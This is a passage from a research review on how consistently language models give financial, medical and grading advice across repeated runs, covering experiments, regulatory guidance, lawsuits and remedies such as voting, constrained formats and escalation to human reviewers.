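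Claude's perfect agreement is also weak evidence of quality. In another ranking task on the same data, Claude returned in each run 20 gene names that were not in the table.

### Which questions are the same?

Nalbandyan and colleagues had the same difficulty with one of their ten wordings, which told the models to reply with only a single letter. Accuracy on both multiple-choice exams fell sharply for every model, and they left that wording out of their main results to avoid exaggerating the effect. The instruction may have discouraged the models from working through the problem first. It wouldn't change the question for an exam candidate, who can reason silently, but it may change it for a model that reasons by writing.

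Everyday phrasing is harder still, because the way people write reveals things about them. Suppose one patient writes "I have tightness in my chest" and another writes "sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing, but my chest feels tight". Both describe chest tightness, and politeness is no reason to change the advice about going to hospital. But "probably nothing" could be a habit of speech or could mean that the tightness is mild, and a doctor would ask which.

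The same question applies to the experiment on savers by Choukhmane and colleagues. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that women were more likely to use words such as "family", "grocery" and "pay", while men used words like "strategy", "crypto" and "growth". Someone who mentions groceries may have a tighter budget, which would justify different advice, or may just describe the same budget differently. The model recommended lower saving rates to people who had never used AI for financial advice. In simulations, following that advice left them with almost $100,000, or 6%, less at age 60 than people who had used AI for this before. The two groups differed in their circumstances as well as their prompts, so we can't tell from this gap alone how much of it came from wording.

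*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* sorts facts about a client in advance by whether they should change the advice. Risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income should change it. Age, marital status and type of job may change it, and gender and ethnicity should not. This scheme is sensible for choosing among three portfolios, but it doesn't transfer to prescribing drugs or planning pensions, where pregnancy or sex can be relevant.

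A detail's relevance also depends on what else the adviser knows. Age, for example, adds much less information once a client has stated a 30-year horizon. The researchers note that, strictly, age shouldn't matter at that point, but they find it defensible to be more careful with an older client, who has fewer years left to live. All three models chose safer portfolios for older clients. The odds of a riskier portfolio for a 62-year-old were 0.43 times those for a 28-year-old with Gemini and 0.16 times with Claude.

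Even when everyone agrees that a detail should affect a recommendation, models may respond to it in opposite ways. GPT 5.5 and Gemini chose much safer portfolios for clients saving for education than for those saving for retirement, while Claude chose riskier ones.

### Tailored or uniform advice

The case for tailoring is that ignoring relevant information makes advice worse. For example, giving every patient the same dose would be consistent but dangerous. When a client leaves something out, the model has to make an assumption, and one based on the available clues should be right more often than the same assumption for everyone. Uniform advice can also disadvantage some groups. A retirement plan based on the average life expectancy of men and women together would tend to leave women short of money in old age.

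Chatterjee offers Peat an explanation of this kind for the larger emergency funds. A model might have picked up that minority men take longer to find a new job, and so advise them to save more. If so, the advice could suit many of the people who receive it, but it would be wrong for a man with a very secure job, who would keep thousands of dollars in cash because of what happens to other people.

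The main argument for uniform answers is that the person receiving the advice can't see such a guess. The Georgia study's African American clients would have received a figure without learning that a white man with the same salary and family got a lower one, so they would have had no reason to correct it. The mistakes also fall repeatedly on the same people, those who differ from their group's average, and a small difference in savings or stocks compounds over a working life. Uniform answers are also easier to check, because either of two clients with the same finances can question a difference between their portfolios.

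These arguments conflict less when the model states its assumption or asks about it. If it says "I've assumed that finding a new job would take you six months", the client can correct it, and the advice can then depend on their job prospects rather than a guess based on race. Bakshi and colleagues found that asking let models distinguish a client who had misread the risk question from one who had changed their mind. A patient who sounds frightened may need a gentler explanation than one who sounds calm, but not a different decision about going to hospital.

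Experiments on consistency should include changes that ought to alter the advice as well as changes that ought not to. Otherwise, a model that recommends the same portfolio to every client would get a perfect score. Researchers could write down beforehand that adding a pregnancy to a patient's description must change the choice of drug, that a shorter investment horizon must not raise the share of stocks, and that a different name must change nothing.

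## Legal, regulatory and incident records

Few rules require software to give the same answer twice. Banks, clinics and schools have duties concerning the quality of each decision and the records that support it, and inconsistent answers become a legal problem when they make one of these duties harder to meet. Some of these duties are binding law, but most of what regulators have written about running a model repeatedly on the same question is advice.

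### Suitable advice and an audit trail

In the United States, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary client must follow Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule. The broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the client's best interest, given the client's finances, goals and tolerance for risk. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules require firms to make sure that a personal recommendation suits the client. These duties apply whether the advice comes from a person or a program. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its existing rules apply to generative AI, and added no new ones.

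The rules apply to each recommendation separately, so two different answers can both comply. A saver who is told to hold 60% in stocks one day and 70% the next may have received suitable advice both times. Larger changes are harder to defend. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, Claude Opus 4.7's recommendations for some investors changed by at least 30 points between runs. A firm using such a model would have to justify whichever portfolio the client received, and an examiner could ask why the same facts supported a different one.

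American brokers must also keep copies of what they send to clients. A stored answer shows what the client was sent, but an auditor may want to know how the software reached it. *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, part of a voluntary AI governance framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, warns that reproducing a model's past behavior is "often impossible" without deterministic decoding and tightly controlled inputs. Deterministic decoding means setting the temperature to zero, which several of the strongest hosted models no longer allow. A bank that uses one of these models may be unable to regenerate an old answer for an auditor, even if it kept a copy.

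FINOS also describes how variation undermines testing. A model that makes a mistake in one run out of ten will usually pass a single test, and the mistake can then appear after release but not recur when an engineer tries to reproduce it. In one of the entry's examples, an assistant answering a compliance question cites different regulations depending on which documents its search finds. The examples are illustrations, with no named firm or recorded loss.

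### Repeatability as the FDA defines it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what companies should submit to sell a device that uses AI. The FDA defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility as the closeness of agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. Its main example is a sensor on a patient's body. A repeatability test keeps the same operator and device, and a reproducibility test changes them.

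The operator of a chatbot is the person typing, so two doctors who describe the same patient in different words would be testing its reproducibility. Shyr and colleagues adapted the definition of reproducibility differently, by changing the style of reasoning the prompt asked for. A hospital would probably set that style once for everyone, so their scores are weak evidence of what happens when doctors describe a case in their own words.

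The FDA's suggested statistics also need adapting. They are the standard deviation of a patient's repeated measurements and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. If software puts a patient's stroke risk at 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the coefficient of variation is 10%. Recommendations such as "restart the apixaban" and "hold it" have no average, so a company would need a measure like pairwise disagreement instead.

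Shyr and colleagues write that the FDA's draft recommends quantifying variability, which is a little stronger than what it says. The FDA writes that a device "may need" a repeatability study if it estimates something that an accepted method already measures. For other devices, such studies "can still help" reviewers understand how uncertain the output is. Some diagnostic devices don't need one, for example because repeated scans would expose the patient to radiation, or because the patient's condition changes from moment to moment. Neither reason applies to a chatbot that reads written cases, since a company can submit the same case repeatedly without involving the patient.

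The draft is marked nonbinding and "Not for Implementation", and FDA guidance remains advice even when final. The law requires a company to show that its device is safe and effective, and the guidance describes ways to do so. Finalizing this draft is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

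The FDA also recommends that researchers record which version of a device they used for each patient. Doing so would have helped the Korean cancer researchers described earlier. The agency warns that treating repeated observations of one patient as independent makes margins of error too narrow. The gender and ethnicity tests in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* have the same problem.

### Generative AI in medical devices

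The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices that generate text, and in August 2026 it asked for public comments on a discussion paper about them (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists ten kinds of benchmark test that the agency is considering. One would test robustness, reliability and reproducibility with repeated runs, paraphrased questions, reordered inputs and long conversations. Another would count false confidence about a contested question as a safety failure. The six systems in the ulcer experiment would probably have done badly on that test, because their answers contained no mention of uncertainty.

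The FDA's paper doesn't specify how much agreement is enough. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA acknowledges these devices produce varied outputs but doesn't discuss how a company should set the standard its device must meet. A company that found nine matching recommendations in ten runs wouldn't know whether its device had passed. The threshold probably ought to depend on the decision, since a reversal about a blood thinner matters more than one about a cream for poison ivy. The FDA's proposed grid would scale the evidence required in roughly this way, based on how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong answer would be.

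FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices doesn't create any duties yet. The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out even proposed expectations. The law firm Covington estimates that formal policy could be months or years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the paper with the agency's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019, led to an action plan in 2021 and produced the main guidance years later.

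The paper also doesn't settle which uses count as medical devices. The agency regulates devices rather than models, so a doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot about apixaban may be using a product that no regulator has tested for that purpose.

A device maker faces a further problem if its software depends on another company's model. Lenz says that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new verification, but a generative model's behavior may drift without any distinct change to the device. The supplier may also update the model. The FDA asks for ideas on handling such changes and suggests repeating the original benchmarks after a modification. Innolitics had already proposed running such tests every night to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model.

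Sources disagree about whether any regulated device already uses generative AI. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that none on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics points to an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 and that includes a language model under a clinician's supervision. Both could be right if the product wasn't yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive didn't count it because of its design. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. In such a design, the wording can vary from run to run while ordinary software applies the same medical rules each time.

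### The EU's clause on consistent performance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*).

The words "in those respects" limit the clause to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so on a narrow reading a system has to keep its level of accuracy steady, but its individual answers may change. GPT-3.5 would look consistent by that standard on the radiation exam described earlier, because its score barely changed, even though many of its answers did.

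The same article also requires systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, so a lawyer could argue for a broader reading in which contradictory runs count as inconsistencies within the system. The Act's *Recital 74*, which helps interpret the article, ties the standard to the system's purpose and the state of the art. The test could therefore be stricter for a credit decision than for a study tip, and could become stricter as deterministic servers become more common. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The article leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

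Article 15 also requires the supplier to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. A school or bank would therefore learn how often the system is right, but might still have to run its own tests to find out how often the system contradicts itself.

The clause matters for updates because "lifecycle" covers the period after the sale. An essay grader would be hard to describe as consistent in accuracy if it became much harsher when its supplier moved to a newer model, as happened between two versions of Claude Sonnet.

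The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law delaying them took effect on July 27, 2026. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and education, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is August 2, 2028, according to the accounting firm EY. FEDIL says the delay is meant to allow time for technical standards, guidelines and national authorities to be ready before enforcement begins.

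Investment advice isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 generally won't apply to a chatbot that suggests how much of a client's savings to put into stocks, however much its advice varies. It will apply to a bank's credit-scoring model. A bank that offers such a chatbot would still have to meet the ordinary rules on suitability.

### Grades and appeals

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes education systems that evaluate what students have learned. From December 2027, a school in the EU that uses a model to grade exams will therefore need a system that meets Article 15 of the Act. Outside the EU, a student who disputes a grade mostly depends on the rules of the school or exam board.

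Variation between runs makes an appeal unfair if the school just runs the model again. In the earlier example of an exam with a pass mark of 10, a paper that the model gives 9.5 on average has a 31% chance of passing each time the model grades it. With three appeals, it would pass at least once 67% of the time. Students who know they can appeal would get extra chances to pass that equally good students who accept the first result wouldn't get.

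If a deterministic model regrades a student's paper on appeal, it will return the original mark every time, so the appeal can never succeed. An appeal is useful only if it brings in a different judgment, so a teacher should read the paper. The school should also keep the first mark, the criteria and the model version so that the teacher can see what the student is disputing.

### Do courts punish inconsistency?

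Prabhune and colleagues argue that recent lawsuits have made consistency a "legal imperative" rather than a technical preference. None of the four cases they cite was mainly about a model giving different answers to the same question.

Only one of the four cases, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, is cited for a finding of liability. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and in November 2022 Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

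The inconsistency in the Air Canada case was between the chatbot's answer and the airline's web page. The tribunal didn't examine whether the chatbot would have answered differently on another day. Air Canada would have been just as liable if the chatbot had given every customer the same wrong answer, and it could have owed money to many more of them. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

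In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, claims that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants join but doesn't decide whether the claim is true. Mobley alleges a pattern of disadvantage to the same groups, which a perfectly repeatable tool could produce but random variation in recommendations wouldn't. Prabhune and colleagues also cite *Harper v. Sirius XM*, another case that alleges hiring bias.

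The fourth case Prabhune and colleagues cite, *Raine v. OpenAI*, comes closest to their argument. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide claim that ChatGPT's answers contributed to his death, and Prabhune and colleagues see a risk when models don't follow safety-critical behavior consistently. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is inconsistency within one conversation rather than between separate runs. The parents' complaint is about the harmful answers their son received, and it would be no weaker if every user had received the same ones.

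Variation could still be evidence in court. If a client's lawyer reran the client's questions and got safer advice in nine runs out of ten, the firm would find it harder to argue that it had a reasonable basis for the tenth. A firm that couldn't reproduce its own advice would also struggle to explain it. These uses of repeated runs are plausible, but there is no example in the four cases.

### Evidence of harm in use

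No one knows how often varying advice has harmed a client, patient or student. The experiments measure only how often recommendations change, and the lawsuits cover only individual outcomes that someone noticed and could afford to dispute.

Incident records may miss harm from inconsistent advice partly because people usually see only one answer. A patient who restarts apixaban on a model's advice and bleeds cannot know that the model would have recommended waiting in another run, and neither can the doctor unless she asks again. If anyone reports the case, it will probably be recorded as bad advice or a known risk of the drug. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news stories, so they are poorly suited to finding this kind of harm. A lack of reported cases there would be weak evidence that inconsistent advice is harmless.

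Methods for monitoring medical AI after release are also unsettled. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes a separate FDA request for comments on how to identify and deal with performance drift, including changes in a device's inputs and outputs. If the FDA is still asking how to detect such changes, hospitals probably don't measure them in a standard way.

Even good monitoring would have to distinguish inconsistency from harm. If restarting apixaban and waiting are equally good for a patient, a model that alternates between them does no harm on average, although similar patients get different treatment for no reason. If one option is worse, the harm depends on how often the model recommends it and how often doctors follow that advice. A hospital could estimate the harm by saving each question with the model version, sending a sample of the questions again,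 and comparing outcomes for patients whose doctors followed different recommendations. It would need many patients, because doctors overrule some recommendations and most patients would do well either way.

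## Trials of remedies that leave the model unchanged

Most hospitals, banks and schools use a model that another company trained, so they can't change the model. They can change the prompt, the documents they send with it, the software around the model and the number of runs. Deterministic servers give the same answer whenever they receive exactly the same prompt, but repeated runs then can't show whether another answer was almost as probable. Other remedies either make one answer clearly more probable than the rest or use the disagreement among answers from several runs.

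### Fixed formats and option lists

Constrained decoding forces an answer into a fixed form. Before the software draws each token, it sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the form and rescales the rest. The form can be JSON (a text format that other programs can read) or a list of permitted answers such as "restart" and "hold".

Suppose a model would answer "restart" 50% of the time, "hold" 30% and something vague 20%. If the prompt lists "restart" and "hold" as the only options, the probabilities become 62.5% and 37.5%, and pairwise disagreement falls from 0.62 to 0.47. The whole reduction comes from removing the vague answers, so a model that already split 60/40 between the two options would still do so.

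A list of options does harm if it leaves out the best one. In the ulcer case, a choice between "restart" and "hold" excludes the smaller preventive dose that GPT-o1 suggested.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that forcing a model to answer in a set format can't lower its accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format permits the correct answer. The constraint then takes probability only from other answers, so the correct answer's probability stays the same or rises. Developers have long suspected that forced formats make models reason worse, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to comparisons in which the prompt or the requested format also differed.

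In one test, six models had to join the last letters of several names, and a second model then extracted the answer from their reasoning. Restricting the extraction to valid answers raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points but barely changed the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds and prompts.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a format lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on GPT-OSS-20B (a noisy result) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. These losses don't contradict the proof, because it holds the reasoning fixed. If the format also applies to the reasoning, it can change what the model works out, which can raise or lower accuracy.

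*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that enforcing a format on three hosted models had almost no effect on content, changing the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Enforcement didn't guarantee valid outputs either, and GPT-5.4's share of them fell from 87% to 81%. A fixed format mainly makes answers easier to compare, which helps in measuring consistency.

### Supplying reference documents

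If the prompt contains the relevant passage, the model can copy the answer instead of relying on its training, which usually makes that answer more probable. *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* tested this on rare genetic diseases that affect the face, asking each model every question five times. On every set of questions, retrieved information raised the average share of answers that matched the most common one, and GPT-4o reached 95.8 to 99.0%. At 95.8%, up to 21% of the questions could still have had a dissenting answer.

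The effect on accuracy depends on how much the model already knows. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* added a German guideline on jaw surgery to the prompts of several models and used an automated judge to mark the answers. The rate of invented content fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose mainly in the weaker models, and the gains in the strong ones were small or insignificant. In one tumor board study reviewed by Konzmann and colleagues, Claude 2 was 89% accurate with a tool that gave it the American cancer guidelines and 86% accurate without it.

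GPT-5.4 Thinking's cancer recommendations kept changing even when it was given the guidelines, because the guidelines leave some questions open. Krollmann and colleagues examined the 14 answers that departed most from the German guidelines, and six, the largest group, recommended further treatment where the guidelines made it optional.

The documents and their order also have to stay the same, because reordering the passages changes the prompt. Khatchadourian and Franco fixed the order of retrieved passages in their output-drift study for this reason. A live web search removes that control, since both the model's search terms and the results can differ between runs.

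### Executing a guideline step by step

A nurse on a telephone advice line notes a caller's symptoms and decides whether the caller needs an ambulance, the emergency department, an appointment or care at home. The nurse follows published guidelines that list questions in order of urgency. The first question answered "yes" determines the recommendation.

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system that makes GPT-5.2 do the same. The model picks out the patient's age, sex and main complaint from the nurse's note. A search narrows 314 guidelines to the closest matches, and the model must choose one. It then marks every question in that guideline true or false, counting anything the note leaves out as false. Ordinary code finds the most urgent question marked true and returns its recommendation. Some questions point to a more suitable guideline, in which case the code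 switches to that guideline and the model answers its questions. The model never chooses the level of care, and an auditor can trace each recommendation to one question.

The researchers compared this with three simpler uses of GPT-5.2. In the first, the model chose the level of care from the note and a list of definitions. In the second, it also had to search the web for triage guidelines. In the third, it read the full text of the guideline that the system's own selection step had picked, then chose the level of care itself. The researchers ran each of the four methods ten times on the same 50 scenarios and compared the answers on a five-level scale of urgency.

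| | Executes the guideline | Reads the guideline | Searches the web | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 96.6% | 91.8% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Average majority share | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| Flip rate, ten runs | 6% | 12% | 26% | 20% |
| Fleiss' kappa between runs | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Scenarios right in all ten runs | 47 | 43 | 28 | 28 |
| Scenarios wrong in all ten runs | 0 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

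Measured by majority share, reading the guideline was almost as consistent as executing it (0.970 against 0.974), but its flip rate was twice as high. The measures differ because executing the guideline gave varying answers in only three scenarios, but those answers split almost evenly, with an average majority share of about 0.57. Reading it gave varying answers in six scenarios, with an average majority share of 0.75. An almost even split would be expected if a single borderline question decided the outcome, because one "true" near the top of the list overrides everything below it.

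The difference between three scenarios and six is too small to prove that execution is more consistent. The evidence on accuracy is stronger, because the researchers also ran each method once on a full set of 566 scenarios, with 14 possible recommendations. Executing the guideline gave the right recommendation in 95% of them, reading it in 90%, web search in 50% and the model alone in 47%.

The model alone was consistent but often wrong. Its answer changed between runs in ten scenarios. In twelve others it gave the same wrong answer all ten times, so running it again would not have revealed the error. Most of its errors were recommendations for more urgent care than people needed. It made this error in 44% of scenarios in the full set, compared with 2% when the system executed the guideline.

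With web search, the model was about five points more accurate than without it, but it changed its answer in 13 scenarios instead of ten. This is weak evidence that searching makes advice less consistent, but good evidence that it doesn't eliminate the inconsistency.

These results make the system look better than it is. The guidelines' publisher wrote the scenarios, each to test one question in one guideline, so a system that follows those guidelines has a large advantage. A panel of five triage nurses was right 94.4% of the time on the 50 scenarios. The system was right in only 41% of the short cases in one outside set and 58% in another. Clinical experts judged that many of those cases couldn't be decided without asking the caller for more detail, which the system couldn't do. The researchers are developing a version that can. The five-level scale also misses some changes, because two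 different recommendations at the same level count as agreement.

The same division of labor between model and code works wherever someone has already written the rules down, as in Schaus and Ronval's exam grader. But code makes only the last step repeatable. If the model misread a client's risk tolerance, a bank that looked up the stock share in a table would carry that error into the portfolio.

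### What voting does

Where there are no rules to execute, the usual remedy is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. If a model recommends one of two options 90% of the time, two single runs agree 82% of the time. That option wins a five-run vote 99.1% of the time, so two such votes agree 98% of the time. If the split is 60/40, the leading option wins only 68% of votes, and two votes agree 57% of the time, compared with 52% for two single runs.

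| True split | Two single runs agree | Two five-run votes agree | Two 25-run votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 82% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 80 / 20 | 68% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 70 / 30 | 58% | 73% | 97% |
| 60 / 40 | 52% | 57% | 74% |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Five votes therefore make recommendations more consistent in clear cases but do little for close ones like the ulcer case, where a patient most needs the help. Twenty-five votes work better but take five times as many model runs.

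Voting also makes wrong recommendations more frequent when most runs are wrong. If a model recommends the better of two options in 40% of single runs, a five-run vote selects it 32% of the time and a 25-run vote 15%. The advice becomes more consistent but less accurate. Averaging numerical advice doesn't correct a consistent error either. In the essay scores, a harsh grader remained just as harsh after repetition.

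Whether voting raises accuracy overall depends on how a model's errors are spread over the cases. Voting can't help a model that gets the same 83% of cases right in every run, but it helps a lot if the model has an 83% chance of being right on every case. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, running a model twice on cases with known answers largely distinguishes these situations. If the model is right more than half the time, a three-run vote is certain to beat a single run when more than twice as many cases get one right and one wrong answer as get two wrong answers.

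For example, if both runs are right in 72% of cases, only one in 22% and neither in 6%, a single run is right 83% of the time, and Liu's formulas put the accuracy of a three-run vote between 86% and 91%. If both are right in 80%, only one in 6% and neither in 14%, a single run is still right 83% of the time, but the vote's accuracy could be anywhere from 81% to 86%. A bank could run this test on a few hundred old decisions before paying for more runs, allowing for sampling error. It would have to repeat the test when the model version changes.

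### Voting in practice

In experiments with recent models, voting has usually brought small gains. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required searching and combining several documents, and ran each question ten times. A three-run vote raised accuracy by 2.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Earlier work on questions without tools had found gains of 5 to 17 points. Mehta attributes the smaller gains to systematic errors, in which one wrong step early on leads an agent to the same wrong answer in run after run. Such errors made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's.

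Results were similar for medical images. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases, 20 times each. Voting across ten runs raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 48.9% on its first answer to 55.3%, the only significant gain. GPT-5 rose from 67.0% to 69.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 74.5% to 73.4%. Because the baseline was a single run, part of Claude's gain may reflect an unlucky first run.

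In the study by Krollmann and colleagues, single runs fully matched the German cancer guidelines 74% of the time, and the majority answer from three runs did so in 70% of cases. The difference is about one patient, so it doesn't show that majority voting hurts, but there is no sign that it helps either.

Results are better for models that judge other texts. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a vote over three runs agreed with human judgments more often than the average single run, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it beat even the best single run. Switching sampling off also steadies the verdict, since the model gives the same answer every time, but it lowered accuracy.

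One possible remedy is to combine different models, which may not make the same mistakes. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and only 34% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the texts. According to the paper, an average over the seven need not be reliable if the models interpret a text in systematically different ways or make related errors.

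Each additional run adds cost and delay. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to answer one of Han and colleagues' cases once and almost 16 minutes to answer it ten times. Its token use rose from 6,300 to about 64,000. GPT-4o took six seconds for one run and one minute for ten. Sending the ten requests at once would shorten the wait but not lower the cost. Mehta puts the cost of three runs at $0.03 to $0.15 per question, which is trivial for a cancer case but perhaps not for a free chatbot.

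### Answering only when the runs agree

Mehta got much larger gains by having the agent answer only when all three runs matched. GPT-5 then answered 55% of the questions and was right on 88.1% of those, up from 79.6% for a single run. Claude gained 6 points and answered 62%, and Llama gained 14 points and answered 54%. Gemini gained only about one point.

The filter discards many correct answers along with the wrong ones. Mehta's figures imply that GPT-5's three-run vote would have been right on about 70% of the questions the filter rejected, so a person reviewing them would mostly be confirming correct answers. About 12% of the unanimous answers were still wrong. Mehta also notes that hard questions cause both disagreement and errors. After adjustment for difficulty, consistency no longer predicted Claude's accuracy, though it still did for the other three models.

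Temperature affects how much can be inferred from a model repeating its answer. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, the conference version of *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked open models multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times.

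| Model and test | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Consistent answers that were right | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge | 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge | 1.0 | 11% | 94% | 43% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B, medical exam | 0.3 | 88% | 74% | 72% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B, medical exam | 0.7 | 60% | 79% | 70% |
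| BioMistral 7B, medical exam | 0.3 | 75% | 34% | 37% |
| BioMistral 7B, medical exam | 0.7 | 34% | 20% | 33% |

On general knowledge, a higher temperature gave fewer consistent answers, and a larger share of them were right. This is expected, because a lower temperature makes a model favour its most likely answer more strongly. If a model splits 75/25 between two options at a temperature of 1, at least nine of ten answers will match only 24% of the time. At 0.3 the split becomes about 97/3, and at least nine match 98% of the time. Agreement at a low temperature is therefore an easy test to pass.

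On the medical exam, the pattern held for some models trained on medical text and reversed for weaker ones. BioMistral's consistent answers at 0.7 were right 20% of the time, the rate for guessing among five options. Filtering by agreement can't make up for a lack of subject knowledge. These were small models, and a filter would have removed few answers from the medium-sized ones, which were far more consistent.

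### Sending disputed cases to a person

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for researchers who use models to label texts, recommends writing down in advance which cases to escalate to a person. These include near-ties between two labels, scores close to a cut-off, and answers that break the required format. If kappa between prompts or between models falls below 0.4, the researchers should escalate or redesign the task. Two people then review each escalated case without seeing each other's verdict, and the researchers report how often the reviewers overturned the model.

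How many cases to send to a reviewer depends on the cost of a mistake. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of a reviewer's time. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $200, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 2.5%, assuming the reviewer gets it right. By that standard, a person should review even GPT-5's unanimous answers in Mehta's test, since about one in eight was wrong. If an error costs $20, the threshold is 25% and the unanimous answers can be used without review.

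Models are unreliable at deciding when to ask for help, although letting them decide would be cheaper. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that how readily models handed over a decision varied widely and did not depend predictably on their size or design. Models also misjudged their own accuracy, and those from the same family sometimes erred in opposite directions. Their decisions came close to optimal when they reasoned for longer and were told the costs of errors and reviews, though only in simple two-way predictions with known costs.

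Agreement between runs is often a better guide to whether an answer is right than the model's stated confidence. Both can be scored by how often they rate a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Mehta's comparison, agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 and stated confidence 0.48 to 0.55. Han and colleagues' results varied by model. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of runs giving the majority answer scored 0.79, against 0.53 for the confidence stated with the first answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated confidence did slightly better, at 0.71 against 0.67. For GPT-4o, neither was distinguishable from chance. Multiplying the two measures gave a score that beat chance for all four models, but Han and colleagues devised it on the same 94 cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

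### Showing the disagreement to the user

Voting and filtering both hide disagreement among a model's answers from the person who gets the advice. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues for keeping it visible. In the cancer study, Krollmann and colleagues warn that a two-to-one vote can hide a plausible minority recommendation that a real tumor board would have discussed. However, ten answers take longer to read than one, and people may draw the wrong conclusion from them.

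Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested whether showing people several answers affects their trust, using 19 people at their university. Each person saw three displays in varying order: one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers, and ten answers with the similar passages highlighted. The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With 19 people spread over four questions, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

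In the interviews, several participants compared the answers and took agreement as a sign that the model was reliable. One said disagreement would lower their trust, but also took the variety of facts in differing answers as a sign that the model was knowledgeable.

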